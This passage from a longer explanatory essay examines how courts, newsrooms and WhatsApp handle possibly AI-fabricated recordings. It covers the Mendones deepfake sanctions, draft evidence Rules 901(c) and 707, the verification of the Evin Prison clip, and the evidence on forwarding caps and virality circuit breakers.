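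Mendones tried to blame Haas for one video. The judge replied that the file's metadata (the data stored with it about how it was made) listed an iPhone 6 Plus, a model far too old to run Apple's AI features, according to eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025). The metadata was a good answer to that excuse, but checking it would be a poor general test because a forger can write any phone model into an unsigned file. In September the judge threw out the case as a penalty. She refused to reconsider in early November, according to TechSpot's *Judge dismisses lawsuit twice due to alleged deepfake video testimony*.

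A flawless fake would lack most of the signs that gave these videos away. The unreachable witnesses would still have been a problem for the plaintiffs, but this came out at a hearing where the judge already had doubts. A visual clue prompted her to make a reliable check, just as something odd in a caller's voice prompted the Ferrari executive to ask about a book.

Courts could make the check routine, so that it no longer depends on a clue. Whenever a recorded statement stands in for testimony, the judge could require the speaker to confirm it under oath, in person if anyone disputes it. Even a flawless video of Geri Haas would have failed this check without a living Geri Haas willing to confirm it. The same requirement can't be applied to footage of an assault or a car crash, because the recording is evidence of an event and the people in it may have strong reasons to lie.

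### What draft Rule 901(c) would change

The federal judiciary's committee on evidence rules has drafted an addition to Rule 901 for such disputes. The draft text in the May 2026 report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) has two steps:

1. A party who says that generative AI fabricated an item, wholly or partly, must present evidence from which a reasonable person could find that it did.
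2. If the party does so, the judge may admit the item only if the proponent shows that it is more likely than not authentic.

The second step changes both the standard and who applies it. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 40% chance that a video is genuine, but accepts that reasonable jurors could put it above 50%. Today the jury would see the video, but under the second step the judge would exclude it. If a judge did admit a video under this step, the other side could still argue to the jury that it was fake.

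The committee's explanatory note adds that testimony from a witness with knowledge won't ordinarily satisfy the second step, because such a witness may sincerely mistake a deepfake for a real recording. The note doesn't distinguish between kinds of witness, but its reasoning fits a friend who recognises a voice much better than someone who filmed the event herself, who might be lying but is unlikely to be mistaken about whether it happened.

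The committee's reporter, the law professor Daniel Capra, has suggested listing facts that could support a challenge at the first step. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, gives the list:

- missing or odd metadata
- inconsistent timestamps
- unexplained edits or compression marks
- no original file, only a later version
- gaps in the chain of custody that would have allowed tampering
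- glitches in the sound or its synchronisation
- the proponent's known use of generative AI tools
- independent evidence that contradicts the item

Brinsa counts at most two of the eight as things a person could see or hear in the recording. The other six could, in theory, still be used without detection. But a careful forger would also supply consistent timestamps and plausible metadata, so the victim of a good fake would depend mainly on outside evidence, such as phone records that place him in another city.

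Some victims won't have any evidence that a recording is fake. A man shown making a threat in his own kitchen, on an evening he spent there alone, can only swear that he never said it. The draft rule doesn't settle whether his sworn denial is enough for the first step. If it is, any defendant willing to lie can force the other side to meet the higher standard. But if judges require more than a denial, the new rule won't help an innocent man when the fake is perfect. Judges could reasonably accept a specific, sworn denial and punish false ones, but that would add work to many honest cases.

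### How Rule 707 differs

The committee has also been drafting a Rule 707, which people often confuse with 901(c). Rule 901(c) is for items whose origin is in dispute, while Rule 707 concerns the reliability of evidence that everyone agrees came from a machine, such as the output of a program that compares two paintings, or a face-recognition match presented by someone who only ran the software.

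The draft of Rule 707 published for comment in August 2025 would have applied the existing tests for expert testimony to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* notes that the draft exempted simple scientific instruments. Many commenters found "machine-generated" too broad. In May 2026 the committee rewrote the rule to cover artificial intelligence instead, require an expert in all but exceptional cases, and make the proponent give notice.

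Both drafts could apply in the same trial. A deepfake detector is an AI system, so a party who wanted to show the jury the detector's score without calling an expert would probably have to satisfy Rule 707. That might be hard, given how badly published detectors did on new generators in 2026.

### Acting now or waiting

The main argument for waiting is that few courts have faced the problem. In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, surveyed federal judges. According to Brinsa, 931 replied (45% of those surveyed), and 15 of them (1.6%) said a litigant had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake. Most of the 15 had seen such a challenge once. The committee cited the survey when it decided in May that an amendment was not warranted, at least for now.

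But the survey counted challenges to evidence, so it missed any fake that nobody challenged. One judge's reply described a federal case in Texas in which an informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material that led to an indictment. Prosecutors later had the case dismissed without explanation, and the fabrication emerged in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established that AI made the material, but the case shows how a fabrication can lead to an indictment without leaving any ruling on authenticity for researchers to count. The survey also left out state courts, and a Virginia judge has called family cases there a hotbed for fabricated images.

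Capra (2024) described the danger that a judge admits a deepfake under Rule 901's "mild standards", the jury can't tell that it is fake, and the trial ends in the wrong result. Delfino (2025), a law professor who has pressed the committee to act, argues that witness testimony and metadata checks may not catch AI manipulation. She also wants judges, rather than juries, to decide authenticity. In Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*, she rejects the view that deepfakes are just another kind of forgery and says the committee's delay would leave judges without new tools for at least three to five years.

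The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has compromised by keeping a draft rule in reserve. The draft would still have to go through public comment, the Supreme Court and Congress, so having it ready saves less time than it seems to. By May 2026 the committee had worked on deepfakes at six meetings and had "prepared, but not approved" the draft, according to its *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026).

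On 15 October the committee heard from a panel of specialists in Boston. Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, said she did not believe any scientific method would be able to detect AI images in future. Devin Norder of Meta said people can't distinguish the output of recent models from authentic media. Both work on provenance systems, so they have a professional interest in this alternative to detection, though the claim about human viewers fits the test results. The draft before the committee was still a working text. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules, partly because of the burden on litigators and the difficulty of defining AI.

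States can act before the federal committee does. A 2025 Louisiana law requires lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify evidence before offering it. It also forbids them to offer evidence they knew, or should have known, was false or artificially manipulated unless they disclose that. Lawyers can do much of this verification without examining the recording, by asking the client who filmed it, on what device, and where the original is. The duty doesn't cover people who represent themselves, as the *Mendones* plaintiffs did.

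### Challenges to genuine recordings

A stricter rule would also give dishonest litigants a new way to attack real evidence, the courtroom form of the liar's dividend. When someone claims a recording is fake, courts have mostly asked what connects the claim to that particular recording. In *Amyda*, the defence lawyer pointed to well-known deepfakes but had no evidence that anyone had altered this video, and the court rejected the argument.

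The committee's note cites two older federal cases. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), an appeals court upheld a trial judge's decision to exclude a demonstration of how easily someone can fake a text message, because the defence had not tried to link it to the messages in the case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a defence lawyer told jurors without any basis that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured", and the judge overturned the verdict in the defendant's favour. Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* concludes from the judges' survey that merely calling evidence a "deepfake" will not succeed in most federal courtrooms.

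Mitchell, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, describes one exception, a trial in which the defence asked a government agent whether someone might have used AI to manipulate a video. The judge allowed the questions over the prosecution's objection, even though the defence could offer no support for the theory. Mitchell proposes that judges remind lawyers of their professional duty not to raise points that have no basis in fact.

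Once jurors have heard a suggestion that a recording may be fake, it may be hard to undo. Maura Grossman, who studies AI and evidence, warns in a Thomson Reuters article that too much talk of deepfakes could make jurors question even legitimate evidence, while too little guidance could leave them examining videos with magnifying glasses. Such close inspection would probably do harm, since both the DF26 volunteers and the Reddit forum called many genuine items fake. However, neither group heard witnesses or cross-examination. A useful experiment would show mock juries real and synthetic versions of the same exhibit, with the same testimony, and let them deliberate.

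### When a phone video is all someone has

Suppose a tenant films her landlord threatening to throw her belongings into the street. She sends the clip to her sister through a messaging app, and her phone later breaks. Under Rule 901(a), her testimony that she filmed the clip and that it shows what happened is normally enough to authenticate it.

If the landlord challenged the clip under the draft rule, he could cite three items on Capra's list: the metadata are missing, the original file is gone, and nobody can account for the copy on her sister's phone. An honest person with a cheap phone and no lawyer would likely have the same three problems.

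How suspicious a missing original file is depends on how often genuine recordings lack one, as with a missing signature. In an invented example, 10 of 1,000 recordings are fake, and 95% of the fakes come without an original file.

| Source of the recordings | Genuine recordings without an original | Chance that one without an original is fake |
|---|---|---|
| Private phones | 60% | 1.6% |
| Company security cameras | 5% | 16% |

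For the tenant, the missing file raises the chance of fabrication only from 1% to 1.6%. A judge would be wrong to treat it as seriously as a gap in a company's archive, and neither figure is nearly high enough for a reasonable person to find fabrication on that fact alone. Applied this way, the first step would protect her.

If the landlord had something more, such as a friend willing to swear that he was elsewhere, she would have to meet the higher standard. A property company in her position could produce access logs and an employee who maintains the cameras. She might need a forensic expert, whose fee could exceed the rent in dispute, and who might be unable to tell the picture from a flawless fake. A phone that signs recordings as it makes them would help only if she owned one and had kept the signed file. Cheaper evidence might come from a neighbour who heard the argument, or from the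 messaging company's record of when she sent the clip, if she knew how to ask for it.

The woman in the Iowa case had even less, since she had not made the video and was not awake for what it showed. Her testimony met Iowa's ordinary standard. Under a rule like the federal draft, if the defendant had produced some real evidence of fabrication, her recognising her own room and his tattoo would ordinarily not have been enough to let the jury see the video.

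## Newsrooms and eyewitness video: verification through sources

An editor who receives a clip of an explosion has hours at most to verify it, while a judge can take months over a disputed recording. The editor also can't compel anyone to answer questions, as a judge can, and may not know who filmed the clip. Newsrooms have developed checks for this situation. Several compare the clip with other pictures of the same place. A perfect fake would pass those, but it would be less likely to pass the checks that involve people.

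### The Evin Prison video

On 23 June 2025 Israel bombed Evin Prison in Tehran, where Iran holds many political prisoners. *We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the day's posts minute by minute. The strikes took place between 11:17 and 12:18 local time. At 12:05 an account on X posted a black-and-white clip, apparently from a security camera, in which an explosion destroyed the prison gate. About a minute later, an ordinary user posted the first video of the aftermath that the researchers could find on X.

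Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Saar, shared the six-second clip. The New York Times, the BBC and the German broadcaster ARD used it and later deleted it, according to DW's *Viral Evin prison blast video is likely AI fake* (2025). The clip was probably generated with AI from an old photograph of the gate.

ABC NEWS Verify, the verification team of Australia's public broadcaster, investigated the strike and the clip separately. Its report, republished as NZCity's *Video of explosion at Iran's Evin Prison suspected of AI manipulation* (2025), confirmed the strike using other videos that the team could geolocate, which showed smoke around the prison. The team consulted Hany Farid, a forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, about the clip. He said the picture quality was too poor for proper analysis, but he had doubts. His colleagues at the company GetReal traced the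 earliest version they could find to a Telegram channel and found a 2023 photograph that matched the first frame. Both the photograph and the frame showed bare branches, which was inconsistent with a strike in June. Two days after the bombing, ABC reported that the strike was real and the clip was suspect, but did not declare the clip fake.

A fake of a real event can still mislead. The clip suggested a precise strike on a gate, but the bombs also killed visitors, nearby residents and prisoners (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Iranian authorities put the death toll at 80. Accounts in the same network then told people in Tehran that the area was safe and urged them to go and free the prisoners. Most of these posts reached few people, though one had 46,000 views. Fittarelli and colleagues think an Israeli government agency or a contractor working for one most likely ran the network.

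### Which checks a perfect fake would pass

Journalists usually begin by searching for copies of a clip's frames, which may show that the clip is years old or lead to the first person who posted it. According to GoTranscript's *BBC Explains How It Verifies Viral News Videos*, BBC staff may then contact that person and consider his possible motives. They can ask where he stood, what happened before and after, and whether he will send the original file and any other shots taken around the same time. The original matters even for genuine footage. Malachy Browne of The New York Times explains in CJR's *The Future of Visual Investigations, If We Can’t Trust Our Eyes* that copies can have altered frame rates, which can make an analyst miss a detonation.

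Journalists check where a video was filmed by comparing its buildings and terrain with Google Earth and Street View. They check when it was filmed by looking at weather records and using SunCalc, a website that calculates the sun's position, to see whether the shadows fit. They also look for people who saw the event.

| Check | Could a perfect forger pass it? |
|---|---|
| Earliest upload | Yes, by posting first, although a new account has no history |
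| Buildings and terrain | Yes, by starting from real pictures of the place |
| Weather and shadows | Yes, by consulting the same records |
| Original file and neighbouring shots | Yes, by generating them too, unless the newsroom requires a trusted device's signature |
| Conversation with the uploader | Often by phone or video, but much less easily in person |
| Independent witnesses | No, if reporters find the witnesses themselves |
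| A source known for years | No, but the source can lie, make mistakes or lose control of an account |

Checking landmarks already failed to expose the Evin clip as a fake, because the forger had apparently started from a photograph of the real gate. Staff of the human rights group WITNESS say video models still struggle to recreate real places consistently, but don't expect this to last, according to the Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT’s core assumptions. Here’s how journalists should adapt*. OSINT, or open-source intelligence, is investigation using publicly available material.

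They also describe a video of a strike on Borhan Street in Tehran that same month. Some investigators declared it genuine after identifying the buildings and comparing it with other footage. Detection specialists found blurring and odd movement that suggested someone had altered it with AI. Nobody disputed that the strike had happened, but the disagreement about the video remained unresolved. Matching a video to a place can therefore make the event more plausible without showing that the video is real.

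Small alterations are even harder to catch. Henk van Ess, who trains investigators, told CJR that he worries most about photographs that are 99% real. If someone changes only the badge on a soldier's uniform, the street and shadows will still match the real scene, and witnesses will confirm that the shooting happened. Only evidence about the badge can expose the change.

The reference images need checking too. A researcher from the investigative group Bellingcat told New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) that satellite images have been a fairly safe standard because companies or institutions usually control them. In July 2026 Google added an AI image generator to Google Earth, then withdrew it after journalists and investigators objected. The generated images carried watermarks and did not appear in the main view that other users see, according to Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after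 deepfake outcry* (2026), but a screenshot of one could still have passed for a real satellite image. A newsroom can avoid this risk by getting reference images directly from the supplier, but the supplier may not provide them. Planet Labs, a large satellite company, stopped releasing daily images of the Middle East in April 2026, for example.

Verification depends on whether a source with a good record can explain how the recording came to exist. A long record is much harder to forge than a video, because a generator can't produce ten years of accurate past work. Saar was a well-known public figure, but he had a strong interest in how the strike looked and was passing on footage he had not filmed.

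### Why three clips can count as one

Several clips of the same event seem more convincing than one. Bayes' theorem shows how much more, using the odds that the event happened:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × L₁ × L₂ × L₃

Each L is a likelihood ratio, or how many times more likely a clip is to appear if the event happened than if it didn't. Suppose an editor gives a rumoured attack a 10% chance of being real, or odds of 1 to 9. Three clips then arrive, each with a likelihood ratio of 5.

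If three unconnected people filmed the three clips, the odds rise 125-fold (5 × 5 × 5) to 125 to 9, which is a 93% chance that the attack happened. If one person supplied all three, the second and third clips add nothing, because anyone able to fake the first could fake the others. The odds then rise only fivefold to 5 to 9, a 36% chance.

Editors seldom know for certain which case they are in. Suppose a real attack would produce a set of matching clips half the time, and one group would fake such a set 2% of the time when there was no attack. The clips can then raise the odds of a real attack by a factor of at most 25 (0.50 / 0.02), however many there are. The editor can therefore be at most 74% confident that the attack happened. To be more confident, she has to find out who filmed the clips.

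The network behind the Evin clip had more than 50 accounts. Within half an hour of the fake appearing, two of them claimed to have heard the explosions. An editor who treated the clip and these two posts as separate witnesses would have counted one operation three times. News organisations can make the same mistake with each other's reports. After an explosion at Gaza's Al-Ahli hospital in October 2023, several newsrooms initially cited the same health ministry statement blaming Israel, so the number of reports added no evidence for the claim.

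Video clips can agree with each other without being independent. When federal officers killed Renee Good and Alex Pretti in Minneapolis in January 2026, journalists at The Minnesota Star Tribune synchronized bystanders' videos using the audio spikes from each gunshot. Poynter (2026) describes how the resulting analysis contradicted government accounts of both deaths. The method is strong when separate people filmed the clips, but a perfect generator could show one invented shooting from three angles with identical gunshots.

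Two sources are more likely to be independent if their interests are opposed. In January 2026 BBC Verify examined videos of body bags at a mortuary near Tehran and matched the buildings to satellite images. Iran's state broadcaster had also shown a reporter inspecting body bags inside the same warehouse, according to the BBC's story as syndicated by MyJoyOnline. The broadcaster and the regime's opponents had little reason to cooperate on a fake.

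### Advice from the Princeton and NYU workshop

In June 2026, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy and New York University's journalism institute brought together journalists, researchers and technologists to discuss these problems. Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues published the resulting report, *Holding the Line* (2026), in July, and a short guide for newsrooms followed in August.

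Princeton CITP's *Newsroom Guide for Authentication and Verification in the AI Age* (2026) separates authentication, which establishes where an item came from, from verification, which establishes whether it shows what people claim it shows. It advises journalists to use different tools at different stages and base their confidence on the combined results, rather than treat any tool as a definitive classifier of "real" and "fake".

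This advice conflicts with what some journalists at the workshop wanted. They complained that a 70% confidence score is no use to them because they and their audiences want a yes or a no. Their frustration is understandable, especially as many tools don't explain their scores, but a tool that turned the same weak evidence into a "yes" would only hide the uncertainty. The score could inform a decision if the developer published how often the tool errs on footage like the newsroom's own.

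In July 2026, detection tools identified a fake photograph of Senator Mitch McConnell on life support because it contained an invisible watermark. His office then released a genuine photograph, but no tool could prove it was real, according to Schellmann and Kshirsagar's *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact* (2026).

Schellmann and colleagues also recommend that:

- developers involve journalists from the start when they build verification tools
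- researchers create reliable ways to confirm that the person on a call is human
- news organisations share the work of verification, much as wire services once pooled reporting
- newsrooms show audiences how they checked a story.

The second recommendation addresses a weakness in nearly all remote reporting, which is that a journalist who phones an eyewitness may be speaking to a synthetic voice. Proof that the person on the line is human would only partly solve this, because people also pose as witnesses. A local reporter who can visit the street and knock on doors chosen at random avoids both problems. Shared verification also needs some care, because when ten newsrooms rely on one team's conclusion, there has been only one check.

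### How the BBC signs its own findings

Most eyewitness footage comes from phones that don't sign it. In March 2024 the BBC began a trial that added a signature later, after its journalists had checked the material. *Embedding transparency, enhancing trust* (Marcus, 2024) describes how BBC Verify staff examine an image's metadata, check the location and weather, and search for other copies. The BBC then attaches their findings to the image under the C2PA standard and signs them. One of the first examples was a story about armed gangs storming a prison in Haiti.

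Like any credential, the signature proves who made the statements, but not that they are correct. If the BBC had signed a mistaken approval of the Evin clip, copies could have kept circulating with a valid signature after the BBC deleted the original.

Newsrooms also have trouble preserving the signatures they receive. One organisation at the workshop had to persuade a supplier to change software that deleted manifests from incoming photographs. The organisation's publishing system still removed them before readers saw the pictures.

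### What source checks cost

Finding witnesses takes far longer than looking at a clip. Human Rights Watch interviewed 22 people about the Evin attack and published *Israeli Attack on Evin Prison an Apparent War Crime* (2025) more than seven weeks after the attack. News organisations can't wait that long. EBU Spotlight's *On the digital frontlines of the Iran-Israel war* estimates that journalists have about 30 minutes to find real eyewitness media before old and unrelated videos swamp it, and that this time is shrinking.

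Delay also gives officials time to spread false accounts. After the Minneapolis shootings, Bellingcat published its findings as it made them instead of spending 24 hours on a full article. Its founder, Eliot Higgins, told CJR that he expected false statements from the government and wanted to publish first. Publishing in stages is a reasonable compromise if each stage includes only what the evidence supports. The Star Tribune's team, for instance, left out a claim that the officer who shot Good had left the scene, because they lost sight of him for a few frames between clips.

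Some errors have little to do with speed or realism. In February 2026 the German broadcaster ZDF showed an AI-generated scene of immigration officers separating a mother from her children, with the watermark of OpenAI's Sora still visible, according to Heise's *ZDF recalls correspondent after AI fiasco*. ZDF's report also presented footage of a 2022 arrest in Florida as current. The broadcaster recalled its New York correspondent, who had taken video from the internet, according to The Local's *German broadcaster recalls correspondent over AI-generated images* (2026). Asking who had filmed each clip could have exposed both mistakes. These are only the errors that became public, so they don't show how often newsrooms make such mistakes.

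Newsrooms can defend a picture more easily when it comes from a photographer they know. In March 2026 critics accused The New York Times of using AI to manipulate a photograph of a huge crowd in Tehran. The newspaper replied that Arash Khamooshi had taken it on 9 March, which let readers consider the photographer's record (TheWrap's *New York Times Defends Tehran Square Image After Allegations of AI Manipulation*). But newsrooms know few photographers in the places where they most need them, and Browne expects shrinking budgets to make investigations harder, especially for smaller organisations (Reuters Institute's *New York Times’ Malachy Browne on the future of visual investigations*).

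The greatest loss would be footage from people who can't give their names. A newsroom can keep a witness's identity secret, but a witness in Tehran may not want to risk her life on that. Some professional photographers also go into hostile areas with cameras that don't sign pictures, because they fear the records could help someone track them. Schellmann and Kshirsagar write that the most dangerous reporting then "arrives looking the least verified".

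### The Evin clip with leaves on the bushes

ABC's doubts about the Evin clip rested mainly on what it looked like. A better forger would have put leaves on the bushes and changed the gate to hide the match with the 2023 photograph. Because the forensic analysis was inconclusive, those changes would have left little visible evidence against the clip.

A newsroom could still have rejected the recording by requiring someone credible to explain who had obtained it and how. Neither the Telegram channel nor Saar's post included that information. The newsroom could have reported the strike without the recording, because Human Rights Watch could interview witnesses and satellites photographed the damage. Amnesty International compared images from before and after the attack to identify four places where munitions had probably landed.

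The same rule would have kept a genuine leaked video off the air if the prison guard who copied it had stayed anonymous. Without detection, an editor can't tell his clip from a forgery. She can ask someone she trusts who knows him, such as a lawyer or a human rights group, to vouch for him. If she finds no one, she can report what other witnesses saw and leave the video out.

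## WhatsApp's forwarding limits: slowing everything equally

No editor has to approve a clip before people share it on WhatsApp, a messaging app with more than two billion users. Even the app's owner, Meta, can't view the clip, because the sender's phone encrypts each message and only the recipients' phones can decrypt it. WhatsApp has therefore tried to slow viral falsehoods by limiting how many chats a user can forward any message to at once.

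These limits apply regardless of a message's content. BuzzFeed News describes a video that incited deadly riots in Muzaffarnagar, India, in 2013. It supposedly showed the killing of two local men, but police found that it was more than two years old and came from another country. A forwarding limit slows a clip like that as much as a deepfake.

### How the limits tightened

In 2018 mobs in India lynched more than a dozen people because of hoaxes spread on WhatsApp. Until that July, users could forward a message to 256 chats at once, according to MIT Technology Review's *WhatsApp is limiting message forwarding to combat coronavirus misinformation* (2020). WhatsApp then began testing a cap of 20 chats worldwide and 5 in India, as Fortune (2018) reported, and started labelling forwarded messages. It extended the cap of five to all users in January 2019, according to an update to its *More changes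 to forwarding* (2018).

Later that year WhatsApp added a double arrow to messages that people had forwarded many times. In April 2020 it announced that users could forward those messages to only one chat at a time (Meta, *Keeping WhatsApp Personal and Private*, 2020). In 2022 it also stopped users from sending any already forwarded message to more than one group at a time.

WhatsApp can enforce these rules without reading messages. WABetaInfo, a website that follows the app's development, says each message carries a hidden counter that goes up by one with every forward. When the counter reaches five, the double arrow appears and the cap drops to one chat. The counter doesn't record who sent the message. It measures the length of the forwarding chain, not the number of copies, so a message that someone posts separately in a thousand groups still counts as new.

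The caps also apply to each forward separately, so a user can reach 20 chats by forwarding a message four times, to five chats each time, or 20 times, to one chat each time.

### What the company's figures leave out

Meta reported that total forwarding fell by 25% worldwide after the earlier limits. In late April 2020, about two weeks after the one-chat cap began, WhatsApp said the number of highly forwarded messages had fallen by 70% (The Next Web, *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying limits*, 2020). The cap probably caused much of that fall, but the comparison had no control group. Forwarding had surged at the start of the pandemic and might have declined anyway.

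Neither figure measures falsehoods, because the company couldn't read the messages. Researchers can read some of them by joining public groups through invitation links or by asking users to donate messages. *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* (Liu, Rahimian and Garimella, 2025) examines donated messages from 5,953 groups in Uttar Pradesh, India. A fact-checker classed 401 of 2,019 often-forwarded items, about a fifth, as misinformation. *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp* (Garimella, Cintaqia and colleagues, 2024) reports proportions of over 25% in an Indian village, 30% among Indonesian students and 10% in Colombia, though each sample had at most 75 people.

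If a fifth of viral messages are false and a forwarding cap prevents 70% of viral messages, whether or not they are false, then out of every 100 it prevents 14 false ones and 56 others. In Uttar Pradesh, the viral messages that weren't false were mostly greetings, religious messages, entertainment, advertising and news, with some hate speech and propaganda.

The cap may work better than this against falsehoods. Liu and colleagues found that harmful messages passed through longer chains and reached more groups than normal messages did, so a cap that tightens as the chain grows should affect harmful messages more. But they had to infer the chains from when messages appeared in the donated groups, since nobody can observe the actual routes.

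### When a cap stops a message and when it only delays it

Mathematicians call this kind of spread a branching process. Each reader passes the message to some number of new readers, and they do the same. The average number of new readers per reader is

R = p × k × g

Here p is the probability that a reader forwards the message, k is the number of chats she sends it to, and g is the number of new readers in each chat. The message dies out if R is below 1, because each round of forwarding is smaller than the last. If R is above 1, it keeps spreading until it runs out of new readers or people lose interest.

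Suppose one reader in ten forwards a message, always to as many chats as the cap allows. The table gives R for chats of different sizes.

| New readers in each chat | Cap of 20 | Cap of 5 | Cap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 12 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 40 | 10 | 2 |
| 104 | 208 | 52 | 10.4 |

In one-to-one chats, lowering the cap from 20 to five stops the message. In groups of 20, each reader still leads to 10 new readers under a cap of five, and two under a cap of one. Which row is realistic depends on who is using the app. In *How WhatsApp Is Fighting Misinformation in Brazil*, Daniels, who then ran WhatsApp, said that most Brazilian groups had about six members. The median group in the Uttar Pradesh study had 104 members, although that study excluded the smallest groups.

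When R stays above 1, a lower cap delays the spread. A message that starts with one reader reaches a million people in four rounds of forwarding if R is 40, six if R is 10, and 20 if R is 2. At three hours a round, that takes 12 hours, 18 hours, or two and a half days. Two and a half days would give a government or a fact-checker a useful amount of time to respond.

The 2020 rule couldn't have caused that much delay by itself, because the cap of one chat begins only after five forwards. With an R of 10, the message already reaches 100,000 readers in the fifth round. The 2022 rule closes most of this gap because it restricts group forwards from the second link of the chain.

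All these numbers are too high for real groups, where many members have already seen the message elsewhere and few people forward it as many times as the cap allows. But if a convincing fake video led 20% of readers to forward it instead of 10%, R in groups of six would rise from 0.6 to 1.2 even under a cap of one, and a message that would have died out would spread.

### Simulations on real groups

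In *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (2019), Melo, Vieira and colleagues tested the caps on networks built from public political groups (5,839 in India, 414 in Brazil and 217 in Indonesia). They linked any two groups that shared a member. They then simulated a message's spread as an infection, with people moving from susceptible (haven't seen it) to exposed (have seen it) to infected (have shared it).

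Three parameters controlled the spread. The virality, α, is the probability that someone who sees the message shares it, and the researchers varied it from 0.001 to 1. β is the rate at which exposed people become infected, a definition that overlaps with that of α. The forwarding cap, φ, was set at 5, 20 or 256.

The message could reach the whole connected network within about 60 rounds, whatever the cap. Lower caps slowed it by a factor of ten according to the paper's results section, but by up to a hundred compared with the original cap of 256 according to its conclusion. Even with a cap of five, highly viral content still reached nearly everyone.

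Delay can still reduce the final audience if people lose interest before a message spreads widely. In the real data, 80% of the images that appeared more than once circulated for no more than two days. With a cap of five and both α and β at 0.1, a message had to keep circulating for about 100 rounds to reach more than half of the users. With timing taken from real images, 60% of the Indian users saw the message within 200 minutes, too soon for loss of interest to limit its spread. Part of that speed came from automated, spam-like posting in the Indian groups.

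These groups are full of political activists and strangers, so messages probably spread through them more easily than through family chats. But the simulation left out every private route between users. Its results are better evidence that a cap of five can't contain a determined political campaign than evidence of how ordinary gossip spreads.

### Ways around the counter

Users can reset the forwarding counter by saving a video and uploading it again, or by copying and pasting a text. In *Don't Break the Chain*, Melo, Hoseini and colleagues (2024) examined about 10 million messages from 1,101 public political groups in Brazil and concluded that users could easily get around the limits. Among duplicates of media that WhatsApp had flagged as "forwarded many times", 59% lacked the flag. Some of the 70% fall that WhatsApp reported could therefore be messages that kept spreading without a high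 count.

WhatsApp has also made its groups larger. The maximum was 256 members when the forwarding caps began and rose to 1,024 in 2022, according to Meta's *Sharing Our Vision for Communities on WhatsApp* (2022). WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is rolling out larger group chats with 1500 members* (2026) reported in November that it was rising again. Daniels argued in 2018 that reaching a million people would take over 4,000 groups, but with 1,500 members in each group it would take only 667.

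The Communities feature, also from 2022, joins up to 50 groups and adds an announcement group that all their members can see. David Nemer, who studies Brazilian political misinformation, questioned the purpose of the forwarding caps in BuzzFeed News, since a single announcement reaches far more people than a single forward. Mozilla (2024), the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, wanted WhatsApp to disable Communities around elections and limit broadcast lists to 50 people and two uses a day. These changes would restrict how many people a sender can reach directly, which the forwarding caps don't.

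### Slowing a topic once it takes off

A platform that can see its posts can use a more targeted measure called a virality circuit breaker, which slows a fast-spreading topic without deleting anything, for example by no longer recommending it. Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, simulated this with 10.5 million Twitter posts from 454 bursts of misinformation during the 2020 US election.

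In their model, the expected number of posts in each five-minute step is exp(α + βv), where α is the normal level of discussion, v is the topic's current virality, and β is how strongly virality affects posting. Virality rises with the number of followers of everyone who posts and fades over time. A circuit breaker that cut v by 10%, starting four hours into a burst, reduced total posts by 45.3%.

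This is less surprising than it looks because v is in the exponent. If βv is 5, cutting v by 10% immediately reduces posts by 39%, and having fewer posts then lowers virality in the next step. To get this result, a platform would have to do much more than hide one post in ten.

The benefit also shrinks if the platform catches only some of the bursts. Bak-Coleman and colleagues therefore simulated two combinations of weaker measures.

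| Measure | Modest version | Aggressive version |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | 5% of topics, virality cut by 10% after two hours | 10% of topics, virality cut by 20% after one hour |
| Removal | 20% of the slowed topics, after four hours | 20% of the slowed topics, after two hours |
| Fall in individual sharing | 10% | 20% |
| Ban after three false stories | Verified accounts and those with over 100,000 followers | Verified accounts and those with over 50,000 followers |
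| Simulated fall in misinformation posts | 53.3% | 63.0% |

Both versions also kept the bans that Twitter had imposed by early 2021. The fall in individual sharing would come from messages asking users to reconsider. The 10% version by itself cut total posts by 26.4%.

Nobody has tested either combination on a real platform. One of the published figures is also wrong, since the paper reports that the existing bans cut misinformation by 30%, with a range of 10.2% to 22.7%. The exact percentages are less credible than the general finding that several weak measures together can do as much as one drastic measure.

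The measures aren't neutral about content, either. Analysts had already identified every burst in the data as misinformation, so the simulation never slowed a true story. A real circuit breaker could respond to speed alone, but then it would also slow reports of an earthquake. If people choose the topics, they have only an hour or two to judge what is true. They don't have to know whether AI made a video, but as more recordings come under suspicion, they will have less evidence they can trust.

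### Who loses when everything slows down

A cap on forwarding slows urgent warnings as much as rumours. If it makes a rumour take 18 hours to reach a million people instead of 12, it does the same to a warning that a dam is about to fail. Meta acknowledged that people forward useful information, and that they had used WhatsApp to organise public support for health workers.

Authorities can partly avoid this delay by messaging people directly. More than 20 national health ministries and the World Health Organization did so on WhatsApp early in the pandemic, reaching people who had asked for information. A nurse who knows that the local hospital has run out of oxygen has no such channel, and neither does a witness whose evidence embarrasses the government.

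The caps limit organised campaigns less. Amit Shah, now India's home minister, said in 2018 that his party had 3.2 million people in its WhatsApp groups and could spread any message, true or false. That means at least 12,500 groups of up to 256 members each. Party workers can post in all of them without forwarding anything, while their opponents may have to rely on forwards.

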